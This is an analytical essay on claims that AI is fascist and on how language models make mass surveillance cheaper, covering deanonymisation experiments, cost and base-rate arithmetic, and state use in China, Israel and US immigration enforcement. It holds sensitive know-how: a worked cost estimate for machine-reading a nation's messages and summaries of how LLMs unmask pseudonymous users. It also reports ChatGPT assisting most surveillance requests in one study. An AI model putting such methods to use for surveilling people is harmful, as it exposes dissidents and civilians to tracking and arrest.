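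The first of the flyingpenguin post's two objections to the comparison with the bomb concerns Stafford Beer, whose maxim about the purpose of a system Geuter relies on. Beer designed Project Cybersyn, a central computer system meant to coordinate the nationalised economy of Salvador Allende's Chile. By Beer's maxim, the post argues, Cybersyn was socialist because it served socialism, so its politics depended on who operated it. Geuter can't accept this and also condemn every model because of what companies such as Palantir do with some of them. The objection works well against his use of the maxim, but it doesn't address his argument about consent, which concerns how developers make a model and would apply even if everyone used it well.

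The second objection is that some existing models already meet Geuter's conditions. The post names Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the models of the developer Pleias, all trained from scratch on data with cleared rights. One such model is enough to refute a strict requirement if it counts as capable, so "capable" needs a fixed meaning. A modest model will do if the word means "able to correct spelling or summarise a report", but public projects may never qualify if it means "as good as this month's best commercial model", because that standard rises whenever they get close to it.

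Having the legal right to use a work is not quite the same as having its author's consent. A writer who released her work under an open licence years ago agreed to let others reuse it, but she may not have imagined that they would train a model on it, and long-dead authors never gave permission for any reuse. If Geuter insisted on this difference, he would have to explain why training a model on Victorian novels wrongs their authors when printing a new edition doesn't.

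The post's account of the bomb weakens its own case. In 1961 the US Army introduced the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that a crew of three could fire. The post concludes that the bomb needs central production more than central command, since even this weapon came out of Los Alamos and the Atomic Energy Commission. By the same reasoning, a model on a home computer shows only that distribution can be decentralised. Somebody still had to train it, so the objection depends on public projects that do their own training. The post also concludes too quickly that a model run locally is free of fascism. Running a model at home removes the company's control over it, but a violent extremist can run one too.

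naevaTheRat, a user of the Lemmy discussion forum who defends Geuter, reads him more cautiously, taking him to mean that the machines *as they exist* are fascist artefacts. A model built with everyone's consent would be a separate thing, just as two bridges can have different politics. This reading is faithful to Winner on bridges, but it gives up the comparison with the atom bomb, because Winner argued that every atom bomb needs a strict chain of command. The charge then applies only to particular products, and their makers might answer it by making different ones.

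The flyingpenguin post also retells the Moses story in a way that wrongly implies the overpasses cut Jones Beach off from all buses. The error doesn't affect the argument, since the post uses the bridges only to illustrate a choice that someone could have made differently.

### Who decides what a chatbot treats as true?

Geuter also thinks that the companies behind AI gain control over truth. In a passage quoted in OSNews' *AI as a fascist artifact*, he calls AI "a machine for the creation of epistemic injustice". Philosophers use "epistemic injustice" to mean wronging people as knowers, for example by refusing to believe them because of who they are. Geuter connects this with how fascism replaces debate with belief in power and the leader.

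Training data is one route to this outcome. The flyingpenguin post lists among Geuter's examples image models that pick up racism from the pictures developers scrape for them. A model learns what is common in its data, so the majority's habits become its default unless developers correct them, which they can do to some extent. Schneider recalls that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues suggested smaller datasets designed to counter racism and other forms of oppression, in a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Smaller datasets may produce weaker models, and a company competing for customers has little reason to accept that. The bias then persists because of competition, which regulators could change.

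Owners could control truth more directly, because a company can change its chatbot's answers on a political question for every user at once. Few newspaper owners ever had so many readers. Whether this amounts to control over truth depends on how far people believe the chatbot and how easily they can switch to another. The owner's control is also incomplete. Schneider describes a "not-quite-governable randomness" in language models and says many people use them for play and even subversion, which McQuillan's account leaves out.

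Even full control over truth would not be unique to fascism, because communist dictatorships also decided what their citizens could read and say. One OSNews reader makes this point, asking people not to equate fascism with totalitarian rule in general. Another writes that AI is just a tool, and that a ban would leave it in the hands of those with the worst intentions. A third agrees that tools are neutral but complains that people apply the idea inconsistently, defending guns as mere tools and then cheering when governments target encryption. If that is right, people who call a technology neutral may only be expressing approval of its users.

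### Why does the far right like AI images?

In *AI: The New Aesthetics of Fascism* (New Socialist, 2025), Gareth Watkins argues that the political right has adopted AI-generated pictures because of what they express. An AI picture needs no artist, so posting one shows contempt for a group of workers who are often young, educated and left-leaning. The person posting it also treats truth as whatever they want it to be. Watkins considers the pictures' ugliness their main attraction, and writes that if AI could make art that was "formally competent, surprising, soulful", the right would be repelled by it.

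He cites examples from several countries. The co-leader of Britain First, a small far-right group, posts images of Muslim men laughing at sad white girls on public transport, and the Argentine president Javier Milei uses a lot of AI-generated art. An AI-generated song full of racial stereotypes reached the German top fifty.

The examples show that right-wing politicians and activists use these tools, but they don't show a special affinity, because Watkins doesn't count how often other parties use them. A fair comparison would measure what share of each party's images came from AI, using posts by many parties on one platform over the same months. Watkins also discusses an awkward case for his theory, an AI video in which Keir Starmer's Labour Party presented its policies through animals with human traits. Labour then had to take it down. He suggests that Labour may like AI because its leaders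 regard only conservative values as legitimate. That explanation would let him count almost any use by a centre-left party as support for his theory.

Artists on the left have also used this style. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* describes a digital artwork full of images such as a puffed-up Pope, extra fingers and a dancing Elon Musk, and reads it as an attempt to stop people from assuming too quickly that populism belongs to the right.

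Cost explains part of the pattern, and that part needs no theory of art. Watkins accepts that Britain First could hardly justify paying a full-time designer to make as many pictures as it wants. He finds this excuse less convincing for heads of government, who could easily hire someone. His distinction is reasonable, although speed might matter more to them than money.

For *Fascistic Dream Machines*, an article in the London Review of Books, Claire Wilmot spoke to new recruits on far-right Telegram channels before a large rally in London in September 2025. They knew that the AI images were fake. A woman from Norfolk shared AI pictures of young white women cowering before migrants because, she said, "you can't photograph them, or they'll call you racist." Under a video in which an AI-generated Elon Musk talked about the "great replacement" conspiracy theory, one user wrote that it did not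 matter whether the clip was AI, since it described exactly what was happening in Britain.

Wilmot's interviews only partly support Watkins. Her subjects treat factual accuracy as beside the point, as he claims, but they don't see themselves as mocking truth, because they think the pictures show something real that cameras cannot capture. They also don't seem to enjoy ugliness. Comments on one AI-generated video praised the quality of the AI, but if Watkins were right, better pictures should put these users off. Wilmot quotes only a few people and had no comparison group from other movements, so her evidence can't show how typical they are.

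She thinks the images give form to a desire for a white, Christian Britain without migrants, and that "bad technology and bad information" are not the main problem. This is quite different from claiming that AI is fascist in itself. She therefore thinks fact-checkers can't do much about the images, and she would rather have a Labour government with a better diagnosis of the country's troubles. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff has a similar view of the images themselves. According to *Philosopher*, heise online's report of one of his talks, he calls them "hyperreal images" that deliberately show they are artificial and work as demonstrations of power.

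Watkins adds that AI has a "total lack of utility", and that only the investments of the rich keep it going. This is false today, because language models do a good deal of professional programming and contribute to scientific research. The claim of uselessness is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that AI replaces workers, although both could be true for a while, as they were of McCormick's machines. As the tools improve, more people have ordinary reasons to use them, so using an AI image becomes weaker evidence of a person's politics.

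### Technofascism as a resemblance and as an alliance

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, uses "technofascism" to describe a resemblance, and his paper draws on classic theories of fascism, authoritarianism and totalitarianism to make the comparison. In an interview with the Belgian magazine Knack (Hulstaert, 2026, *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*), he said, for example, that private companies now watch people as states used to and that social media stir up hostility between "us" and "them". He also said that propaganda has become more precise and harder to notice, and that people hand decisions to machines that acquire an authority bureaucracies once had.

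Resemblance is a matter of degree, and a critic can find one by choosing which features to compare. Commercial surveillance resembles secret policing because both involve watching people, but they differ in purpose and usually in what happens to the people being watched. Coeckelbergh also says that technofascism needs no open coercion, because pleasure, convenience and automation discipline people who feel that they are choosing freely. He takes this idea from Herbert Marcuse, who described something similar in the consumer society of the 1960s. It may describe life with a smartphone well, but Paxton and Fuchs both include violence in their definitions of fascism, which would exclude a system without coercion.

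Coeckelbergh's claim is weaker than his wording suggests. He told Knack that he uses the word rhetorically, to shake people awake, and that he is not a technological determinist. He thinks technology can strengthen authoritarian tendencies on a new scale, but that people can still change its course. He also wants Europe to build its own AI to higher ethical standards, which suggests he doesn't think AI is fascist by nature.

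Mühlhoff has reached far more readers with *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* (AI and the new fascism), published in German in July 2025. According to his page for the book, it had spent 50 weeks on the *Spiegel* paperback bestseller list by November 2026. In a review, Walli (2025) quotes its thesis that the fascist potential of the American alt-right grows out of its synergy with elitist ideologies in the technology industry, with AI as the pivot between the two.

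Part of Mühlhoff's argument resembles McQuillan's but is more exact about what people lose. An official who stops someone's unemployment benefit has to apply a legal rule to that person's case, and the person can challenge the decision. An algorithm bases the decision on the past behaviour of similar people. According to Mokre's review of *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, Mühlhoff calls this a move from the individual decision to the "case bet". Depriving people of a legal claim is an authoritarian practice under most definitions, and a legislature can prevent it by requiring a reasoned decision that courts can review.

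Mühlhoff also describes a group of beliefs that runs from transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and brains with technology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. Critics call the group TESCREAL, an acronym that many of the people it describes reject. Mühlhoff links it to the "Dark Enlightenment", whose best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, wants the state to be run much like a company by a chief executive with a monarch's powers. Mokre considers this overview one of the best parts of the book, but notes that committed believers play only marginal roles in both the technology industry and the Trump administration. He finds more substance in the financial and personal ties between the industry and the administration, such as Musk's period at DOGE. These ties could end after an election or a quarrel without changing how the models work.

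Mühlhoff defines fascism by three features: rejection of democracy and equality, readiness to use violence, and the use of technology as an instrument of power. Including technology makes it easier to connect fascism with AI, much as Fuchs's definition makes it easier to connect fascism with capitalism. Mokre objects that democratic governments also use technology to exercise power, and that the definition is too broad to distinguish fascism from other right-wing movements, or even from some left-wing ones. Walli notes that the definition leaves out the desire for national rebirth, which Griffin and most other researchers of fascism consider central. But he credits Mühlhoff with noticing something that earlier theorists neglected, and cites the book's account of how IBM worked with Nazi Germany.

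Mühlhoff sometimes seems to claim that AI has an essence, as when he writes that it is essentially a technology for accumulating, securing and exercising power and control. But in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) maintains that calling something AI is itself a political act, and that no neutral definition can settle which technologies count as AI. If he is right, it is hard to see which technologies a fascist essence would belong to.

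His proposals also suggest that the harm AI does depends on how people shape and use it. By Mokre's account, he wants democrats to treat AI as a technology they can shape, and to reject the idea that it must concentrate power. With the lawyer Hanna Ruschemeier, he has proposed a register that would record the purpose of each trained model, so that a model from medical research could not be used to judge job applicants.

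## How does generative AI change mass surveillance?

When Edward Snowden exposed its data-gathering in 2013, the US National Security Agency was collecting far more than its staff could read. Ball (2026), one of the journalists who reported the leak, writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency had spent billions of dollars, and the only success it could show Congress was helping to catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. London's cameras have a similar weakness, because hardly anyone watches the recordings.

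A shortage of people to read intercepted communications protected the public even where the law did not. Generative AI changes surveillance mainly by removing much of that protection, because LLMs can do the reading.

Before generative AI, states could already automate some surveillance. A keyword filter finds every message containing "protest", including those about a football manager's protest to the referee, but misses organisers who call their march a picnic. Predictive AI worked well on faces and number plates, but people still had to read most free text, especially in dialect. An LLM can often tell from the rest of a conversation whether "picnic" means a march. It can also translate for an officer who doesn't speak the language, summarise a month of someone's calls in a paragraph, guess traits that people never state, and link accounts that they keep separate.

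Generative AI also makes surveillance records easier to search. In +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, gives the example of an officer asking a chatbot whether two people had ever met. The chatbot would draw its answer from records in several databases.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes authoritarian practices cheaper, extends their reach and obscures who is accountable for them, but does not originate them. Simple arithmetic is enough for a rough check of the claim about cost.

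### What would it cost to read everything?

If each person in a country of 100 million sends 50 messages a day, the country produces 5 billion messages a day. At an average of 30 tokens per message (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text and companies charge for it), that is 150 billion tokens. Processing them all with a small, cheap model, at an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, would cost $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year.

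Human readers spending five seconds on each message would need 25 billion seconds a day, or about 870,000 eight-hour shifts. Even at $20 a shift, they would cost about $17 million a day, more than a thousand times as much as the model.

The estimate of the model's cost is probably too low. It leaves out the instructions sent with each batch of messages and the text the model writes in reply. Phone calls would also need transcribing first, and a better model would cost more. But even if all this made the job ten times as expensive, it would cost only about $55 million a year, which most governments of large countries could afford. Collecting and storing the messages would add to the bill unless the state already does so.

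The comparison with human readers also overstates the model's advantage, because no government would have hired 870,000 people to read everyday messages. Secret services used informers and filters to choose whose messages to read. An LLM adds a crude judgement about everyone, including people nobody had a reason to suspect.

### Traits and identities from ordinary text

People reveal more in writing than they intend to. If someone complains about a late tram, an exam and the price of a local brand of bread, a reader who knows the country could guess their city and age without being told either. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, describes how LLMs can work out a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. Only 5.8% of the published research it reviewed dealt with this kind of inference.

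*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites AutoProfiler, a system in which four LLM agents extract sensitive traits from pseudonymous accounts. Its developers reported 85–92% accuracy. Lermen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could work out a person's name from traits like these.

Researchers first selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A second LLM, with access to web search, then tried to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and when it did name someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

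In a larger test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set the system to guess only when it was confident enough for 99% of its guesses to be right, and it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, adapted from one used to identify people from anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Much of the improvement came from letting a model reason about a shortlist of candidates. Giving it more time to reason raised the result from 36.0% to 45.1%, so stronger models will probably do better.

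Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous. In a harder test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films between two artificial accounts and had the system match the accounts. At 99% precision it matched only 2.8% of users. At 90% precision it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A dissident who posts rarely, and about different things under different names, is still fairly hard to identify.

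One of their tests involved people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, and the system apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists the researchers tried to identify. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the number is uncertain. They also mention a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, which suggests that careful editing can still protect anonymity.

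A skilled investigator would have recognised the clues in all these experiments, but would have cost more. At $1 to $4 a person, investigating everyone in the country of 100 million would cost $100–400 million. A government could spend far less by reading everyone's messages cheaply and then investigating only the people flagged by that first reading.

### Why most of the people flagged would be innocent

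Suppose the government is looking for 10,000 protest organisers among these 100 million people. Its model flags 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The resulting list contains 9,900 organisers and 999,900 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on it are organisers.

If *p* is the share of organisers in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged people who are organisers is:

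*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.98%

So few of the flags are right because organisers are rare. For even half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

Police who must justify each investigation can do little with such a list, since it contains about 100 innocent people for every organiser. A second check with the same error rates would leave a much more useful list of 9,801 organisers and 9,999 others, if its mistakes were independent of the first's. But two models given the same messages will often make the same mistakes, and both may misclassify the same sarcastic remark.

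They could also tell the model to flag only the clearest cases and accept that it will miss most organisers. Lermen and colleagues estimated that, when identifying accounts, their system could find at least 9% of matches with 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That is also the proportion of organisers in the example. The estimate is shaky because they tested the system on only about 5,000 accounts that had no match. A single wrong guess among those would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%, so the 9% depends on there having been none at that level of confidence. The estimate requires errors to be about as rare as one in a million, and 5,000 accounts are too few to show that.

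A ruler who wants to frighten people can still use such a list, because organising a protest raises a person's chance of being on it from 1% to 99%. That is a strong deterrent even though almost everyone on the list is innocent. The million people flagged by mistake may also become more cautious, which the ruler might welcome. But false alarms waste police time and lose him goodwill, and if loyal citizens were punished almost as often as organisers, loyalty would offer little protection. These figures don't show whether the deterrent keeps rulers in office.

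In Xinjiang, the government tolerated such errors. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that helps police there monitor and arrest Uyghurs. Early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, but the police had orders to follow the system without question. The platform used predictive AI, but a government could give the same orders about an LLM's output.

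### What OpenAI found among its own users

OpenAI has published some of the most direct evidence that people use chatbots to help develop surveillance tools. *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The tool ran on other companies' models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*, the operators claimed to have used the tool to send Chinese security services live reports about protests in the West.

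Later cases were similar. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan platforms such as X and Reddit for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs were travelling. A third asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information, without the organisers' names. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another group, also probably from China, that sought help designing monitoring systems.

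These users mostly used ChatGPT for advice and for drafting text. It did not do the monitoring in the "probe" case, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used either of the proposed tools. An ordinary database could compare bookings with police records without AI. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it presents them as part of its argument for "democratic AI" shaped by American principles. It can see only its own customers, so its reports would not cover a police force running an open-weight model on its own computers.

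It is unclear how many such requests a model would refuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) found that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance (60%). Many of the requests sounded like routine engineering, such as one to design facial recognition for 500 camera feeds. In that case, a generative system would help plan a predictive one.

### China

China built its surveillance state mainly with predictive AI, above all facial recognition. During the "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces, and visited them at home to warn them off. They did this without LLMs, which were just becoming widely available.

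Ryan and colleagues, whose report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) received funding from the Human Rights Foundation, looked for newer uses in procurement documents, job advertisements and official websites. The clearest one they found involves minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to make good models in their languages profitable, and commercial models such as DeepSeek handle those languages poorly. The state is therefore paying for the work. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops LLMs in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory's stated aim is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track online topics and sentiment and give early warning.

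Police bureaus across China announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, and one in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements. These announcements are good evidence of what the government wants, but weaker evidence of what it can do. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate. They consider generative AI to be at a fairly early stage in "city brains", which combine a city's cameras and sensors in one command system.

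More than 100 job advertisements for online censors showed that companies still need people to interpret satire and coded speech, and to review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. AI has therefore replaced few human readers so far in these two languages, which also have the fewest.

### Israel

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, found that existing models could process the standard Arabic of newspapers but not the Arabic that Palestinians speak on the phone. According to +972 Magazine, which investigated with Local Call and *The Guardian*, the unit began training its own LLM on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Even ordinary calls, such as one telling a friend to come outside, were useful as training data. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, but the reporters could not establish whether the army had started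 using it.

Much of the material came through Israel's control of the phone network. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* summarises reports that the unit stored recordings of ordinary civilians' calls on Microsoft's cloud, where officers could play them back.

Smaller language models were already used generatively, to transcribe calls and translate them into Hebrew, and predictively, to flag people whose words suggested "troublemaking" or predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Commanders in the West Bank no longer needed to know Arabic or wait for the unit's translators before choosing whom to arrest. One source said that "sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month."

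The sources said that in the West Bank the scale of arrests mattered more than the models' accuracy. Israel can hold Palestinians there for renewable six-month terms without charge or trial, often on vague suspicion, so a false alarm has few consequences for the army. The ruler in the example is in the same position, but here the government is elected and rules people who cannot vote it out. The sources also said that the models had greatly increased the number of arrests, which is harder to establish because the war in Gaza began in the same period and would have led to more arrests anyway. The army did not answer detailed questions, but said that it uses technology in a "rigorous process" to ensure accuracy.

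The Israeli army used Lavender, an AI system that scored people by their resemblance to known militants, to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender was predictive rather than generative AI, but +972 Magazine's reporting on it shows how people may treat a machine's output. The army knew that about 10% of Lavender's results were wrong, and the magazine's sources described human approval as a "rubber stamp".

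### US immigration enforcement

The United States publishes more about its systems than China or Israel does. By law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must keep a public inventory of its AI uses. Two entries describe generative tools that Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, ICE has used commercial LLMs since May 2025 to summarise tips submitted online, suggest a category for each case and translate tips in other languages. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a second tool, ELITE, which uses an LLM to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants so that officers can build "leads" for enforcement. DHS says that officers check the results, so it did not classify ELITE as a "high-impact" use, a label that would have required stricter safeguards.

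Reporters have described ELITE as more than a tool for tidying addresses. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites 404 Media, which obtained the user guide. ELITE shows officers a map of possible deportation targets, with a dossier on each and a score for how likely the address is to be right. Officers can use the map to choose neighbourhoods for raids. The tool draws on data from other departments, including Health and Human Services. Both accounts may be accurate. The LLM extracts the addresses, but most of ELITE's power comes from merging databases, which governments could do long before ChatGPT. Still, officers would have found many of the addresses too laborious to extract by hand, so the LLM probably adds people to the map.

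Hendrix also describes predictive ICE tools. Mobile Fortify matches faces and fingerprints against government records, and in one raid it misidentified the same woman twice. The Biden administration developed the "Hurricane Score", which estimates how likely a migrant is to miss required check-ins. The inventory therefore includes tools from governments of both parties.

Monitoring political speech would be closer to what Glasius calls an authoritarian practice than finding an address is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) says that US agencies increasingly use AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) cites reports of a "Catch and Revoke" programme in 2025 that reviewed the accounts of foreign students. Neither group makes clear whether the tools were generative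 or predictive.

Researchers at Georgetown University, whom Hendrix also cites, found that ICE's surveillance deterred people from enrolling in healthcare, reporting crimes and connecting their homes to utilities. Their research began with data brokers and merged records, so it shows the effect of being watched by ICE rather than of LLMs.

### Encryption, law and unreliable output

The cost example assumed that the government could read every message. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, and an LLM cannot summarise an encrypted message. People who use encrypted apps are therefore much better protected than the example implies, at least until the police seize someone's phone or the government blocks the app. Encryption also does not protect public posts or data that agencies buy from brokers.

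Ball gives a hypothetical example in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months building up a posting history and then join the Signal groups where protesters organise. Undercover officers have always infiltrated groups, but each can keep up only a few identities. Ball says existing models could run such personas, but he doesn't claim that this has happened.

The law could limit how agencies read messages as well as how they collect them. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using LLMs on foreign intelligence erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. A rule that lets an agency collect messages in bulk may have been tolerable when analysts could read only a few of them, but it permits far more surveillance once a model can read them all. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), she warns that the Pentagon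 could use its access to commercial LLMs to surveil Americans. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people* asks whether an address with a confidence score can justify an arrest without a proper warrant.

Legislatures could close some of these gaps fairly easily. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, supports a Massachusetts privacy bill that would keep the federal government from obtaining companies' data on residents. Britain has left such gaps open by exempting its intelligence agencies from many of its rules on AI, according to Privacy International. Laws also work only if officials obey them. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases.

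Critics of the surveillance argument sometimes reply that LLMs are too unreliable for police work. Goshen himself warns that they "hallucinate", or produce confident answers with no basis in the records. A careful agency therefore has good reason to check everything, which brings back part of the shortage of human readers. Errors may also make matters worse for people under suspicion, since a detainee who never sees the evidence can't point out a mistranslation. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that officials who did not build such a tool tend to trust it more, and that its guesses could incriminate people.

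### Can people use the same tools against the watchers?

LLMs can also help people stay anonymous. A model that recognises revealing details in a text can remove them, and Lermen and colleagues cite research in which LLMs anonymised writing while keeping it useful. Some clues usually remain, and a writer has to be careful in every post because an investigator may need only a few slips. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) presents a tool for disguising an author's style, but leaves testing it against the strongest LLMs to future work. It also notes that identifying authors has legitimate uses, such as forensic work and countering misinformation.

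Journalists and watchdogs can use LLMs to read leaked files or thousands of pages of contracts. They were even shorter of staff to read documents than the police were, so LLMs may help a small newsroom more, relative to its budget, than they help an intelligence agency. But a newsroom cannot intercept phone calls or order a health department to hand over its records, so it depends on leaks and on what the government chooses or is obliged to publish.

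In the DHS inventory, for example, more than 80% of the risk management fields, which would have shown how DHS assessed and monitored its tools, appeared to be empty. Hendrix's organisation, Tech Policy Press, turned the inventory into a searchable tracker so that readers could compare entries from year to year.

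## Does AI help authoritarian governments stay in power?

People under surveillance may stay at home, or they may grow angrier and find other ways to organise, so surveillance does not necessarily make a government harder to overthrow. The best evidence comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local police purchases of facial recognition with how much unrest followed. Facial recognition is a form of predictive AI, and the data end in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

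### Police purchases and protests in China

The researchers took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They matched these by prefecture, the level of government below a province, with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

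Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more events than usual in one quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it. Something else, such as a local slump, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the study used local weather, such as thunder, which affected whether people in a prefecture joined in when there were protests elsewhere in China but was unlikely to affect police purchases directly. Unrest predicted by the weather had an even larger effect on purchases.

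It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that already had more AI. Without the terms that adjust for place, quarter and local economy, their main estimate is:

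*U* = 0.918*W* − 0.008*A* − 0.227*WA*

*U* is unrest, *W* is how much the weather favours unrest, and *A* is the police's existing stock of facial-recognition contracts, all measured in standard deviations from the average. One extra unit of favourable weather raises unrest by 0.918 where the police have an average stock, but by 0.691 where their stock is one unit larger, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI made no difference.

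AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect on protests. If the result arose because well-run local governments buy new technology and also have fewer protests, these purchases should have shown the same pattern.

The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half. The technology also seems to have mostly flattened peaks of unrest, because in a three-month period with average weather a larger stock of AI made hardly any difference (0.008). That figure may understate the benefit to the police, however, since they bought the most AI where they most feared unrest. The counts also depend on news reports, so if police forces that buy AI also put pressure on local reporters, protests would seem to decline even if they didn't. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local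 unrest, and that results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The study also found that in the two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar unrest gained less, so police work itself seems to have helped, probably through the data and income it brought. The police contract also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export, although very few exported at all.

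Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which unrest leads the government to buy facial-recognition technology, the purchases improve the technology, and the better technology strengthens the regime. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They looked only at facial-recognition companies, so they can't tell whether the contracts drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. State demand has also advanced technology in democracies, as when US military research led to the internet.

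### Selling the technology abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest. Mature democracies did not buy more in such years, and American exports were not measurably skewed towards either kind of government.

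The researchers also report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, once they adjust for how much other advanced technology each country buys. Without that adjustment, mature democracies bought more, with an average of 18.2 deals per country against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

Much of the data came from companies' announcements, and American firms may prefer not to announce a sale to a dictator. Excluding the United States made little difference to the comparison between China and the rest of the world, so this is less of a concern. The effect of the imports is harder to establish. When autocracies and weak democracies bought Chinese systems during unrest, their political institutions tended to get worse. But a government that has decided on a crackdown will probably buy cameras, restrict the courts and harass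 newspapers all at once, so the cameras may not be what makes the crackdown succeed.

### What carries over to language models?

The pattern of buying after unrest may well extend to LLMs, since Chinese police bureaus quickly announced that they had adopted DeepSeek. The effect on protest is less certain. Facial recognition helps police identify people in a crowd and offers protesters little, whereas an LLM is useful to both. Truex notes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* that some observers expect chatbots to undermine dictatorships because they are difficult to censor. A study of LLMs like the one on facial recognition could therefore find that they reduce unrest less, or that they increase it.

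The benefit to industry is probably weaker too. Developers of facial recognition need data like a police archive of named faces. Such an archive is much less useful for building a chatbot, because most of a chatbot's training text comes from books and the public internet. Government money can still make a difference where the market is too small to support development, as with China's models for Uyghur and Tibetan.

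### Six systems in six countries

Governments can also use AI to escape scrutiny, which may help them stay in power, though the effect would take longer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, none of them generative, across ten stages of their life, from the first idea to their current state. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found much the same ones in both.

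| System | Where it is or was used | Purpose | A feature that weakened accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Look for suspects in public places | Procedures vary, and the rules are a patchwork of recommendations |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flags possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
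| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel | Marks suspected militants | Analysts spent about 20 seconds per target, checking that it was a man |
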